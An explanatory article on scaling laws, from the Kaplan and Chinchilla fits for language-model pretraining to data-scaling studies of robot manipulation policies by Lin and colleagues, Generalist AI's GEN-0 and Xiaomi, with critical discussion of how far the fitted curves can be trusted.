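# Scaling laws beyond text pretraining: robot dexterity, reinforcement learning and generalisation

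## What a scaling law is, and what text pretraining established

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of data it is trained on, or the compute used to train it (the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP). Researchers find one by training a range of small models, measuring each, and fitting a curve to the results. If the curve still holds at larger scales, it predicts the performance of a much larger model before anyone trains it. The best-known scaling laws describe the pretraining of language models, the first and broadest stage of their training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Researchers have since looked for similar curves in robotics and reinforcement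 learning, where the evidence is newer and patchier.

### The power law and its floor

Pretraining has a convenient measure of performance, the loss. It is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next, and it falls as prediction improves. When data is the limiting input, the usual formula is:

L(D) = E + B / D^β

L is the loss and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of data removes because text is not fully predictable. Even a perfect predictor cannot be sure whether "she ordered a cup of" will be followed by "tea" or "coffee". B sets the size of the removable part of the loss, and the exponent β sets how fast that part shrinks as D grows. Without E, the formula is a power law, y = b × x^a with a = −β, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Adding E makes the curve flatten towards a floor at E,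 called its asymptote.

Suppose β is 0.1. Ten times the data then multiplies the removable loss by 10^−0.1, or 0.794, which cuts it by about 21 percent. Halving the removable loss takes 2^(1/0.1) = 2^10, or roughly 1,000, times the data. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage because part of it is irreducible. If the total is 2.7 and 1.7 of that is irreducible, ten times the data lowers the total to about 2.49, a fall of less than 8 percent.

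### Kaplan and Hoffmann

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell as a power law in each input when the others were plentiful, with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5 percent. Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide hardly affected the loss.

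They fitted these laws without a minimum loss, though they acknowledged that the trends "must eventually level off". They also calculated that at around 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, so at least one of the two must fail by then. They said this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model trains on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D only as C^0.27, where C is compute. By this rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on less than twice the data. Laboratories largely followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher,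 with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best division in three ways. They trained models of fixed size for different lengths of time; they fixed the compute and varied the size, which produces a valley of losses with the best size at the bottom; and they fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

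L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The term in N is the loss added by having a finite model, and the term in D is the loss added by having finite training data. The fit gave E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a given compute budget C = 6ND, the N that minimises the loss grows as C to the power β/(α + β). The three methods estimated that power at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model and data should grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 for ten times the compute. The resulting ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

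Much of the difference between the two data exponents, 0.095 and 0.28, comes from the loss floor, which only the second fit includes. At a loss of 2.5, with a floor of 1.69, only about a third of the loss can be removed. If that third is due entirely to limited data, an exponent of 0.28 on it behaves like an exponent of about 0.09 on the total loss. Exponents from fits with and without a floor are therefore not comparable, and the same problem recurs in robotics.

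The disagreement over allocation took some years to explain. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed it to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how training steps shrink over a run. The 2020 study had used one schedule length for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the gap to the 2020 study's parameter count, which left out the embedding parameters that turn tokens into numbers. These are a large share of the total in small models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced the older law and then corrected it step by step. Counting the compute of the last layer brought the exponent for model size to 0.70, correcting the warm-up period at the start of training brought it to 0.60, and tuning the optimiser brought it to 0.52. The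 runs behind that last figure used no learning-rate decay, which is evidence against the schedule being the main cause.

So the equal split prevailed, although the formula behind it also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted them, getting a floor of 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.37. The 2022 team confirmed that its optimiser had stopped too early. Its published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with its own advice, while the refit implies about 20, which agrees with it. This error is a reason for caution about exponents quoted to three decimals.

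In 2026 the Hoffmann formula is still the usual starting point for fitting scaling laws, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls it arguably the most popular. Newer formulas forecast better. On 112 expensive runs kept out of the fit, *Skaling* (2026) reports an average error of 0.60 percent for its own formula, about a quarter of Hoffmann's. The limited supply of new text is a bigger problem. The classical laws work well when new text is available but, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, do not distinguish new tokens from repeated ones.

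### What one can ask of a law

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, list three questions that a developer faces before a large training run:

- What is the best performance this budget can buy?
- How should the budget be divided, for instance between model size and data?
- Which training settings, or hyperparameters, should the run use? (The batch size, meaning how many examples go into each update, is one; the learning rate is another.)

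A scaling law can answer one of these questions well and another badly. Refitting Hoffmann's formula changed the expected loss but not the recommended ratio. Poor settings can also distort the other two answers. A badly tuned optimiser and a wrong warm-up were part of the reason the field built oversized models for two years. According to Zheng and colleagues, the 2020 and 2022 studies left the question of settings open, and the Chinese company DeepSeek took up all three questions for language models in 2024 and tested its forecasts on larger runs.

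### Four grades of evidence

People use "scaling law" for claims of very different strength. From weakest to strongest:

1. More input helps.
2. A curve fits the measured points.
3. The curve passes a forecast test: fitted to small runs, it predicts a larger run that was not used in the fit.
4. The same form and exponent hold across setups, such as other datasets, models or tasks.

If a team's model trained on 1,000 hours of recordings outperforms its 100-hour model, the team has shown that more data helps. That may justify collecting more, but it isn't enough to predict how well a model trained on 10,000 hours would perform, because many different curves fit two points.

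Two formulas can fit the measured range almost equally well and still predict different limits to improvement. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 training runs on program code. Hoffmann's had a mean error of 1.03 percent and a floor, the loss at which improvement ends, of about 0.22. A more flexible formula had a mean error of 0.82 percent and a floor of zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that an error in the floor also distorts the exponent.

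This is why forecasts matter. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) puts the practical use of a fitted law in extrapolation, so correctly predicting a run in the middle of the fitted range is weak evidence that the law is useful. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that a forecast's uncertainty grows with the logarithm of its distance from the fitted range. If the exponent is off by 0.01, the predicted removable loss is off by about 2 percent at ten times the input and about 7 percent at a thousand times. Errors of that size are tolerable for a loss curve fitted to hundreds of runs. A robot study may have six points and an exponent uncertain by 0.1, which is enough to double or halve the prediction at a thousand times the input.

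Zheng and colleagues write that neither founding study validated its predictions at larger scale, which is a little harsh on the second, by Hoffmann and colleagues. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, around 190 times the largest budget in their fixed-compute experiments. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0. This single comparison supports the advice to build smaller models and train them longer, although Chinchilla also had a better optimiser. It does not test a predicted loss or show that 70 billion parameters are better than 50 billion.

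Evidence that a scaling law carries over to other data is mixed even for text. Hoffmann's team repeated the fixed-compute experiment on another web corpus and on code, and again found a nearly equal split between model size and data, with exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.53. *Scaling Laws for Code* finds that the same form of law fits code, but its constants imply an exponent of about 0.38, so data should grow considerably faster than the model.

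The statistics of the data may explain that. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted data exponents from how quickly the correlation between tokens in a text fades with distance and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more context. The predictions matched small models trained on two text collections. Two collections are limited evidence, but if exponents do come from the statistics of the data, there is little reason to expect recordings of robot arms to have the same exponents as English prose.

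### Why robots and agents are a different case

A policy is the trained model that turns what an agent observes, such as camera images or the state of a game, into actions. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains it by rewarding the results of its own attempts. Dexterity is skilled manipulation that depends on fine control of contact, force and, often, several fingers, as in threading a needle rather than pushing a box.

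Language models could be trained on text that people had already written for other purposes. No comparable record of grips and joint movements existed. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) wanted to vary the number of rooms and objects for a single task, but they found no existing dataset with enough of either and had to record their own. They also noted that robotics still lacked comprehensive scaling laws. Every point on a robot scaling curve requires labour both to gather the demonstrations and to watch the robot attempt the task.

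An RL agent can keep producing data by acting, but that data changes as the agent learns. As it improves, it reaches new situations and stops visiting old ones. A text corpus stays the same whichever model is trained on it, so D, the amount of data, means the same thing for a small model and a large one. Because of this difference, Zheng and colleagues expect that RL may follow its own scaling laws.

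A success rate, the share of attempts in which the task is completed, cannot exceed 100 percent, so a rising power law cannot describe it for long. Researchers instead fit a power law to the failure rate, or fit the success rate with a sigmoidal curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits sigmoidal curves to older language models' benchmark scores and checks them on newer models. The curves held up on four of six tasks, but in mathematics the attainable score for a given amount of pretraining compute kept rising as the field's methods improved.

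Success rates can also jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. A robot that completes each step of a ten-step task with probability 0.9 finishes the task 35 percent of the time, and raising that probability to 0.99 raises the success rate to 90 percent. Imitation learning has a measure similar to a loss, action-prediction error, which is the difference between the action a model predicts and the recorded one. But Lin and colleagues found that it often failed to track how well the robot performed. In RL, the raw reward is often no smoother than success rates, so some researchers convert it into Elo, a relative rating.

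Last, the choice of test cases matters. In-distribution tests come from the same source as the training data, such as the same kitchen and the same cup in a new position. Out-of-distribution tests differ in kind, such as a kitchen or cup the robot has never encountered. Kaplan and colleagues found that language models trained on web pages did somewhat worse on books and Wikipedia, but the gap stayed roughly constant as the models improved. This may not hold for robot policies. A policy can keep improving in the room where people recorded its demonstrations and still fail in another room.

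## One manipulation task in new rooms with new objects

The main controlled study of how robot policies generalise to unfamiliar places is by Lin and colleagues, released in October 2024 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They took one manipulation task at a time and measured how performance in new surroundings depends on the number of environments in the training data, the number of objects, and the number of demonstrations of each. The study used more than 40,000 demonstrations and over 15,000 trials on a real robot.

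### How the study worked

People recorded the demonstrations without operating a robot, using a hand-held gripper called UMI (Universal Manipulation Interface) that carries a camera. Software then reconstructed the gripper's path from the video. About 90 percent of the recordings were usable. The tracking fails in dark rooms and in front of blank walls, and a large moving surface such as a drawer can make the software treat the camera as stationary, so the team avoided drawers.

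The policies were trained with Diffusion Policy, an imitation-learning method that starts from random numbers and refines them over several passes into a short sequence of movements. The scaling experiments used two tasks. In Pour Water, the robot grasps a bottle, tilts it over a mug and sets it down on a coaster. The bottle stays capped, so no water flows. In Mouse Arrangement, the robot pushes a computer mouse straight if necessary, picks it up and places it facing forwards on a mouse pad.

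For each task, the team ran three experiments: one with 32 objects in a single environment, one with a single object in 32 environments, and one with 32 environments that each had a different object ("environment-object pairs"). They recorded 120 demonstrations per object, environment or pair. In each experiment, they trained 21 policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects, environments or pairs, using between 1/32 and all of the demonstrations.

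All the tests used objects or environments that were not in the training data. Each policy got 40 trials, either five in each of eight new environments or five with each of eight new objects. A tester scored each step of the task from 0 to 3, and the normalised score is the total divided by the maximum, so it ranges from 0 to 1. This is more informative than a success rate because it gives partial credit to a robot that grasps the bottle but misses the mug. To limit bias, the team shuffled the 21 policies, ran them all from the same starting position and had the tester score them blind.

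### Six fitted power laws

Lin and colleagues fitted their power laws to what they call the optimality gap, the distance from a perfect score:

Y = 1 − normalised score, with Y = β × X^α

X is the number of training objects, environments or pairs. The exponent α is negative because the gap shrinks as X grows. The fits are for policies trained on all the available demonstrations. The last column is calculated from the exponent.

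| Task | X | Fitted gap | Correlation (r) | Gap removed by doubling X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour Water | Objects | 0.825 × X^−0.703 | −0.987 | 39% |
| Pour Water | Environments | 1.180 × X^−0.844 | −0.960 | 44% |
| Pour Water | Pairs | 1.068 × X^−0.579 | −0.980 | 33% |
| Mouse Arrangement | Objects | 0.826 × X^−0.697 | −0.991 | 38% |
| Mouse Arrangement | Environments | 0.827 × X^−0.466 | −0.966 | 28% |
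| Mouse Arrangement | Pairs | 1.263 × X^−0.683 | −0.942 | 38% |

The correlation is between the logarithms of X and Y, and −1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a straight line. All six correlations are close to −1, good evidence that the gap shrinks steadily over this range. The exponents are far larger than the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text, but the comparison means little because X here counts rooms and objects instead of tokens.

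Each line is fitted to six points, from 1 to 32. Lin and colleagues decided that this was too few to justify a third parameter for an irreducible gap, so their formula assumes that enough variety would eventually bring the score to 1. The formula also fits poorly at the low end. Three of the six lines start at a gap above 1, which would mean a score below zero. In Mouse Arrangement with pairs, the fitted line has every doubling removing 38 percent of the gap, but the first doubling removed only about 2 percent and the last removed 62 percent. Part of that discrepancy may be noise from 40 trials per point, but a true curve that bends downwards on logarithmic axes would also produce this pattern.

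### Why variety counted and repetition did not

About 450 demonstrations of Mouse Arrangement gave a score of 0.39 when spread over 4 environment-object pairs and 0.85 when spread over 32 pairs, with about 14 demonstrations each. The corresponding scores in Pour Water were 0.59 and 0.77.

Extra demonstrations of the same pairs raised the scores at first, but the scores levelled off at 50 demonstrations per pair (400 for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32). In a separate experiment with 16 environments and four objects in each, the Pour Water score rose from 0.48 with 64 demonstrations to 0.78 with 400, but was 0.73 with 6,400. The correlation with the number of demonstrations was only −0.62 for Pour Water and −0.79 for Mouse Arrangement.

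The choice of test probably accounts for much of this. The fiftieth recording of one bottle in one kitchen still helps a policy learn the movement, but it contains almost no new information about other bottles and kitchens. Once the policy has learned the movement, most of its remaining errors in a new kitchen come from the kitchen being new. Training with more objects can partly make up for a lack of variety in rooms, but only when there are few rooms. In a single environment, using four objects instead of one raised the Pour Water score from 0.14 to 0.36. With 16 environments, it made almost no difference (0.74 with one object in each, 0.73 with four). Lin and colleagues therefore recommend using as many environments as possible, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each.

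Later work mostly agrees that variety in the training data helps. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, pretrained a model separately on three equal-sized samples from a collection of over a million robot recordings, then fine-tuned each version on the same four tasks. A random tenth of the scenes gave an average score of 0.33. A tenth of the tasks, hand-picked for their relevance to the test, gave 0.36, and a random tenth of the recordings from every task gave 0.46. The last sample scored highest even though fewer of its recordings contained the skills the test required. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites a similar result from Black and colleagues, who kept the amount of data fixed and spread it over 3 to 104 locations. Performance in unseen homes generally improved with more locations, and with 104 it approached that of a model trained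 in the test homes.

Results from simulation are similar. *Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to build varied simulated scenes from pictures of real ones, and found that more scenes improved generalisation when the amount of robot data stayed fixed. In *ArtManip* (2026), a robot hand opens and closes objects with moving parts. Its success rate on unseen objects rose from 29.4 percent with one training object to 85.0 percent with 30.

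But not every kind of variety helps. Shi and colleagues found that differences in speed between human demonstrators made the policy perform worse, because the same camera image was paired with different movements. Correcting for speed raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain as using 2.5 times as much pretraining data. Lin and colleagues had already advised data collectors to agree on how, and how fast, to do each task.

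More demonstrations of the same task can help a great deal when the surroundings do not change. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation on fixed tasks, such as putting a square peg into a hole, and varied how precise the robot had to be. Here the failure rate did fall as a power law in the number of demonstrations. With a clearance of 10 millimetres between peg and hole, the exponent was −0.72, so halving the failure rate takes about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. At 4 millimetres the exponent was −0.19, and halving it takes about 38 times as many. Each point came from a single training run, so the exponents are uncertain, but the difference between the two clearances is large.

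*RoboManipBaselines* (2025) compared three policies on five simulated fixed tasks. Success often did not rise steadily with more demonstrations, and sometimes it fell. The 50-demonstration plateau may therefore not hold for a factory that wants a robot to fit one connector at one bench. Lin and colleagues gave that figure for tasks about as difficult as theirs and said that more dexterous tasks might need more demonstrations.

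### One afternoon of collection

Lin and colleagues tested their advice on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people spent one afternoon collecting 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object every time. In eight new environments with new objects, the robot succeeded in 87.5 percent of its attempts to fold a towel and 90 percent of its attempts to unplug a charger. The same method had success rates of 85 percent for Pour Water and 92.5 percent for Mouse Arrangement.

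Each of these figures comes from 40 attempts. With so small a sample, the true success rate for the towel could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 95 percent, and the measured rate was only 60 percent in two of the eight environments. The result is still impressive for an afternoon's work. It confirms the collection recipe, but it provides little evidence about the exponents, because the team did not fit a curve to either new task or predict a score beforehand.

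### The network and the choice of measure

Besides the afternoon's data, the policy relied on a network already trained on a much larger collection of images. This network, DINOv2, served as the visual encoder, the part that turns camera images into numbers. On Pour Water, with 32 pairs and half the demonstrations, the full system scored 0.90. It scored 0.03 when the encoder was trained from scratch, and 0.00 when the pretrained encoder was left unchanged during robot training. The power laws therefore describe what robot data adds when the policy starts with a strong pretrained vision model and keeps training it.

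A larger visual encoder also helped, with scores of 0.66, 0.81 and 0.90 for three increasing sizes. Enlarging the network that generates the movements brought no gain, with scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83 for the small, medium and large versions. Lin and colleagues suggest that the small network may already have enough capacity for these movements, or that nobody has yet found an action network that scales well. The first explanation is quite plausible for a single task, but a robot with hundreds of tasks might still need a larger network.

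They also tried to replace the human scores with action-prediction error, which needs no robot trials. In Pour Water, the error tracked the real scores almost perfectly with pairs, with a correlation of −0.98. With objects the correlation was −0.73, and the error rose when the number of training objects reached 16. Adapting the visual encoder by training only a small set of added weights gave a lower error than full training (0.0049 against 0.006) but a much worse real score (0.72 against 0.90). Xu and colleagues rejected the measure for the same reason. A smooth curve in action-prediction error is clearly weaker evidence than one in real scores.

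### How far the curve can be trusted

Lin and colleagues did offer one forecast. For Mouse Arrangement, they calculated how many environment-object pairs a score of 0.99 would take. That means a gap of 0.01, so:

0.01 = 1.263 × X^−0.683, which gives X = 126.3^(1/0.683), or about 1,190

The paper's own figure, calculated from unrounded constants, is 1,191 pairs, which is 37 times the largest number tested. The same calculation for Pour Water gives roughly 3,200.

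The estimate of 1,191 pairs is very sensitive to the exponent. With six points and a correlation of −0.942, the exponent has a standard error of about 0.12. Moving it by that much in either direction, with the line still passing through the middle of the data, changes the estimate to about 530 or 3,800 pairs. An irreducible gap above 0.01 would make a score of 0.99 impossible. However, the measured points steepen, which may mean the true number is much lower.

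Lin and colleagues left the check to future work, and no published study appears to have done it. At 50 demonstrations per pair, it would take nearly 60,000 recordings of people moving computer mice, more than the original study collected in total. The law fits well over a short range, but its forecasts beyond that range appear untested.

*Choose What to Manipulate* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, February 2026) is the closest replication. To examine the shape of the curve, the team built a policy whose instructions are a box drawn around the target object in the camera image. They trained 76 policies on two tasks, throwing away a named piece of rubbish and fetching a named drink, with 1 to 16 kinds of object in the training data. They did much more testing per point than the original study, running each policy on 16 unseen objects in an unseen environment, with 30 trials per object. For every count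 below 16, they also repeated the training with five random selections of objects.

They then compared four formulas for the gap using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A lower AIC is better.

| Formula for the gap | AIC, rubbish task | AIC, drink task |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | −32.7 | −40.3 |
| Saturating, with a floor above zero | −28.2 | −32.7 |
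| Logarithmic | −26.1 | −18.4 |
| Power law | −23.9 | −32.6 |

The exponential curve fits best on both tasks. The saturating curve fits clearly better than the power law on the rubbish task, but the two fit almost equally well on the drink task. Each task has only five object counts, so one unusual point could change the order.

Lin and colleagues fitted a power law to the gap between the score and a perfect score. As that gap shrinks towards zero, the score approaches 100 percent but never exceeds it. Wu and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they argue that a power law cannot describe a capped score because it implies unlimited growth. They also write that, by Lin and colleagues' own account, the law becomes unreliable beyond the fitted range, but Lin and colleagues presented it as a tool for predicting results at larger scale.

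Their comparison is still useful because the two curves that fit best differ over the last few percent. An exponential without a floor closes the gap to a perfect score faster than any power law, so reaching 0.99 would take fewer objects than a power law predicts, while a curve with a floor never closes the gap. We can't tell which is right from measurements of 1 to 16 objects. Even the power law fits fairly well over that range, and its exponents of −0.76 and −0.72 are close to the −0.70 that Lin and colleagues found for objects. This agreement is encouraging, although the margins of error are wide (−0.99 to −0.53 for the rubbish task) and the scoring systems differ, since Wu and colleagues also gave credit for speed.

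They also found that the choice of objects matters. They trained 20 policies on different sets of eight objects, and performance varied considerably. In the rubbish task, policies trained on more varied shapes did markedly better. The number of objects is therefore only a rough measure of how much of the real range the training data covers, and adding many carelessly chosen objects could improve performance very slowly.

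Larger sets of objects are so far available mainly in simulation. *DexRepNet++* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train grasping on 20, 40, 200, 500 and 900 objects. Success on unseen objects kept rising, but only marginally beyond 200 training objects. This suggests that returns eventually diminish, although the learning method and the task are both different.

Datasets recorded with hand-held grippers now extend well past 32 rooms. *RDT2* (2026) describes more than 10,000 hours of recordings from over 100 households, and *HiFi-UMI* (Simple AI, 2026) reports over 20,000 hours from more than 480 scenes. Both datasets were built to pretrain models on many tasks, and neither paper shows how real-robot scores on a single task change with the number of rooms. The *HiFi-UMI* power law, with an exponent of 0.268, relates action-prediction error to the amount of pretraining data. The review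 *Physical AI* (2026) describes controlled scaling studies in robotics as rare and recommends experiments that vary the quantity and diversity of data separately, with the training procedure fixed.

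## Robot models pretrained on 100,000 hours of manipulation and more

Lin and colleagues trained a new policy for every task. Several companies instead pretrain one large model on recordings of many tasks, then post-train it, which means they continue training it on a smaller dataset from the robots and tasks they care about. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI reported that more hours of general manipulation data in pretraining made its model better at tasks it learned later. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi reported a similar result in July 2026. Neither company has shown that its curve predicts the results of a larger training run.

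### The GEN-0 power law

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a company blog post, describes a model pretrained on 270,000 hours of manipulation from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Few of those hours, if any, came from robots. When Generalist AI announced the successor, GEN-1, in April 2026, it said it had pretrained both models without robot data, on recordings from devices that people wore as they worked.

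To measure what the data contributed, Generalist pretrained models on different subsets of this collection. It then post-trained each of them on 16 sets of tasks at once, among them building with Lego and packing fast food. The pretraining and post-training recordings came from different people in entirely different environments, so no model had an advantage from having met the same rooms before. On all 16 sets, models with more pretraining data had a lower action-prediction error after post-training. Generalist describes the relation with a power law:

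L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error on the later task, and D is the number of "action trajectories" in the pretraining data. The constant D_c is the amount of data at which the formula gives an error of 1. Doubling D multiplies the error by 2^−α, a cut of 7 percent if α is 0.1 and 19 percent if α is 0.3. The text of the post gives no value for α or D_c, so readers can't use the formula to calculate L. It also doesn't state how many pretraining runs went into the fit.

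The formula also sets no minimum for prediction error, which may make its forecasts too optimistic. Two people hanging up the same shirt move differently, so even a perfect model could not predict every recorded movement.

Generalist's example is Clothes Handling, a set of tasks in which a robot sorts, untangles, buttons and hangs clothes in a real workplace. The company says it can predict the error a model would reach with 1 billion trajectories. It doesn't define a trajectory, but its 270,000 hours of data come to 972 million seconds. Unless the trajectories overlap or last less than a second each, the prediction extrapolates beyond the data the company had. The post reports no later run that checked it.

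Generalist also tested the models on real robots, with evaluators who did not know which model they were watching. After post-training on 5.6 hours of task-specific data, 1 percent of what the company had, models with more pretraining succeeded more often on average. The highest success rates, up to 99 percent in certain cases, came from combining the full pretraining collection with all 550-plus hours of task data. Because this used about a hundred times as much task data, it is weak evidence of how much pretraining alone helps.

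The GEN-1 announcement gives more useful figures for GEN-0. GEN-0 succeeded in 50 percent of attempts at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, 81 percent at folding boxes and 62 percent at packing phones. A version with no pretraining succeeded in 2, 13 and 42 percent. The effect is large, but the comparison covers only full pretraining and none, so it can't test whether success rates follow a scaling curve.

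The power law describes prediction error, which Lin and colleagues found to be an unreliable guide to real performance, so a clothing company told that its error will fall by a fifth can't tell from that how many shirts the robot will hang. *Physical AI* cites another case, the robomimic study, where the saved version of a policy with the lowest validation loss performed significantly worse than the version that completed the most tasks.

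### Small models that stop improving

Generalist's other main claim is that larger models benefit more from additional pretraining. It plotted prediction error on a long task, entirely withheld from pretraining, against pretraining compute. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve, and the 7-billion model did best. Generalist calls this a "phase transition" and says that the small models ossified.

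Ossification is a model's failure to keep improving when given more or different data. The term comes from Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), who pretrained language models on English text and then fine-tuned them on Python code in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. Pretraining helped when Python data was scarce. When it was plentiful, the smallest pretrained models did worse than identical models trained on Python alone, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of that size could make good use of. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that pretraining had left the weights in a position that further training could not easily change. They added that better tuning might have fixed this, but they did not investigate. *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) reports the same pattern in models of molecules. The pretrained models started ahead but improved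 more slowly, and beyond a certain amount of data they fell behind models without pretraining.

In both of those studies, the evidence is that a model with no pretraining does better than a pretrained one. Generalist's chart doesn't include that comparison. It shows small models levelling off, which has a simpler explanation. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model of fixed size N can never get below a loss of E + A/N^α, however much data it trains on, so a small model reaches its limit early and at a higher loss. The formula predicts this for text without assuming rigid weights or a phase transition.

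Generalist could tell the two explanations apart by training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on one task with abundant data and comparing it with the pretrained one. If the model trained from scratch does better, pretraining has done harm. If both stop at the same error, the model is too small.

The distinction matters because Generalist says language models ossified at around 10 million parameters and robot models at around 1 billion, and takes the hundredfold gap as a sign that physical skill needs far more computation than abstract reasoning. That comparison works only if the same thing happened in both cases. The results also cover only models of 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters, so they can't show where between 1 and 6 billion a threshold lies, or whether there is one.

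Generalist scaled the compute axis so that the full run of the 7-billion-parameter model equals 1.0. Dividing every value by the same number doesn't change the shape of a curve or the exponent of a power law, so readers can still compare the models with one another. But without a figure in FLOP, outsiders can't tell how much compute a 1-billion-parameter model uses before it stalls, or compare GEN-0 with another company's model.

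### The source of the recordings

Generalist's own experiments suggest that some trajectories are more useful than others, which the GEN-0 law doesn't account for. Generalist pretrained models on eight datasets from three outside collection partners and fine-tuned each model on ten sets of long tasks. Some datasets covered specific tasks, others came from people doing anything they liked, and the rest fell in between.

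On dexterous tasks, the worst dataset led to a prediction error 4.6 percent higher than the best. Two datasets from the same partner and the same class, one labelled for objects and the other for skills, differed by 4 percent. Errors that follow a power law fall slowly as data is added, so closing a small gap can take a much larger percentage increase in data. Closing the 4.6 percent gap would take about 18 percent more data with the HiFi-UMI study's exponent of 0.268, and about 57 percent more with an exponent of 0.1.

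The ranking also depends on the measure. Generalist calculated a second one, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises a model for proposing actions that are unlikely given the recorded ones. On the tasks drawn from real-world applications, the dataset with the highest prediction error had the lowest divergence. In Generalist's experience, models that do well on both measures respond best to further imitation learning. A model with a high error and a low divergence tends to retain several different ways of acting, which can help if reinforcement learning comes next. So the best data may depend on how the company plans to train the model afterwards.

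Generalist's table doesn't establish its conclusion that quality and diversity matter more than volume, because it omits the size of each dataset, and volume could explain some of the differences. Other work supports the narrower claim that the source of the data matters. In *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), adding either hand-held gripper recordings or first-person video to robot recordings helped, and combining all three worked best. *Physical AI* also notes that robot trajectories are highly correlated, so much of a robot dataset behaves like repeated data. An extra hour of recording in the same warehouse may therefore be much less useful than an hour in a new one.

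### Xiaomi's runs up to 20,000 hours

Xiaomi's robotics team describes its experiment in much more detail in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). People recorded over 100,000 hours of manipulation with UMI hand-held grippers, the device that Lin and colleagues used, in more than 1,700 settings, including homes, shops, factories and outdoor spaces. That was too much to label by hand, so Xiaomi cut the recordings into equal segments and had a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, describe how the grippers and objects moved in each one. This took about two weeks.

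In the robot model, a version of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model pretrained on images and text, interprets the camera view and the instruction, and a smaller network generates the movements. Post-training adapts the model from grippers to robots, and from descriptions of changes in a scene to ordinary commands. The full post-training dataset has about 10,000 hours, including more than 7,200 from Xiaomi's own robots.

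Xiaomi's compute budget limited its comparison of data amounts to about 20,000 hours instead of the full 100,000. It pretrained the 5-billion-parameter model on 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 percent of those 20,000 hours, gave each version identical post-training, and tested it on four tasks: storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The post-training data included these tasks, but the test used new rooms and objects, and Xiaomi did not fine-tune the models for any particular task or room. The 10,000-hour figure below follows from Xiaomi's statement that the last doubling added 6 percentage points.

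| Model | Hours of pretraining on manipulation | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5B | None | 26% |
| 5B | 2,500 | 53% |
| 5B | 10,000 | 69% |
| 5B | 20,000 | 75% |
| 2B | 20,000 | 61% |
| 10B | 20,000 | 79% |

The 5,000-hour model scored between its neighbours. More than half of the rise from 26 to 75 percent came from the first 2,500 hours, which shows that some pretraining is much better than none. The evidence on scaling is the smaller rise from 53 to 75 percent over the next three doublings. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots* reported a rise from about 25 to 75 percent alongside the 100,000-hour figure, but didn't mention that the comparison stopped at 20,000 hours.

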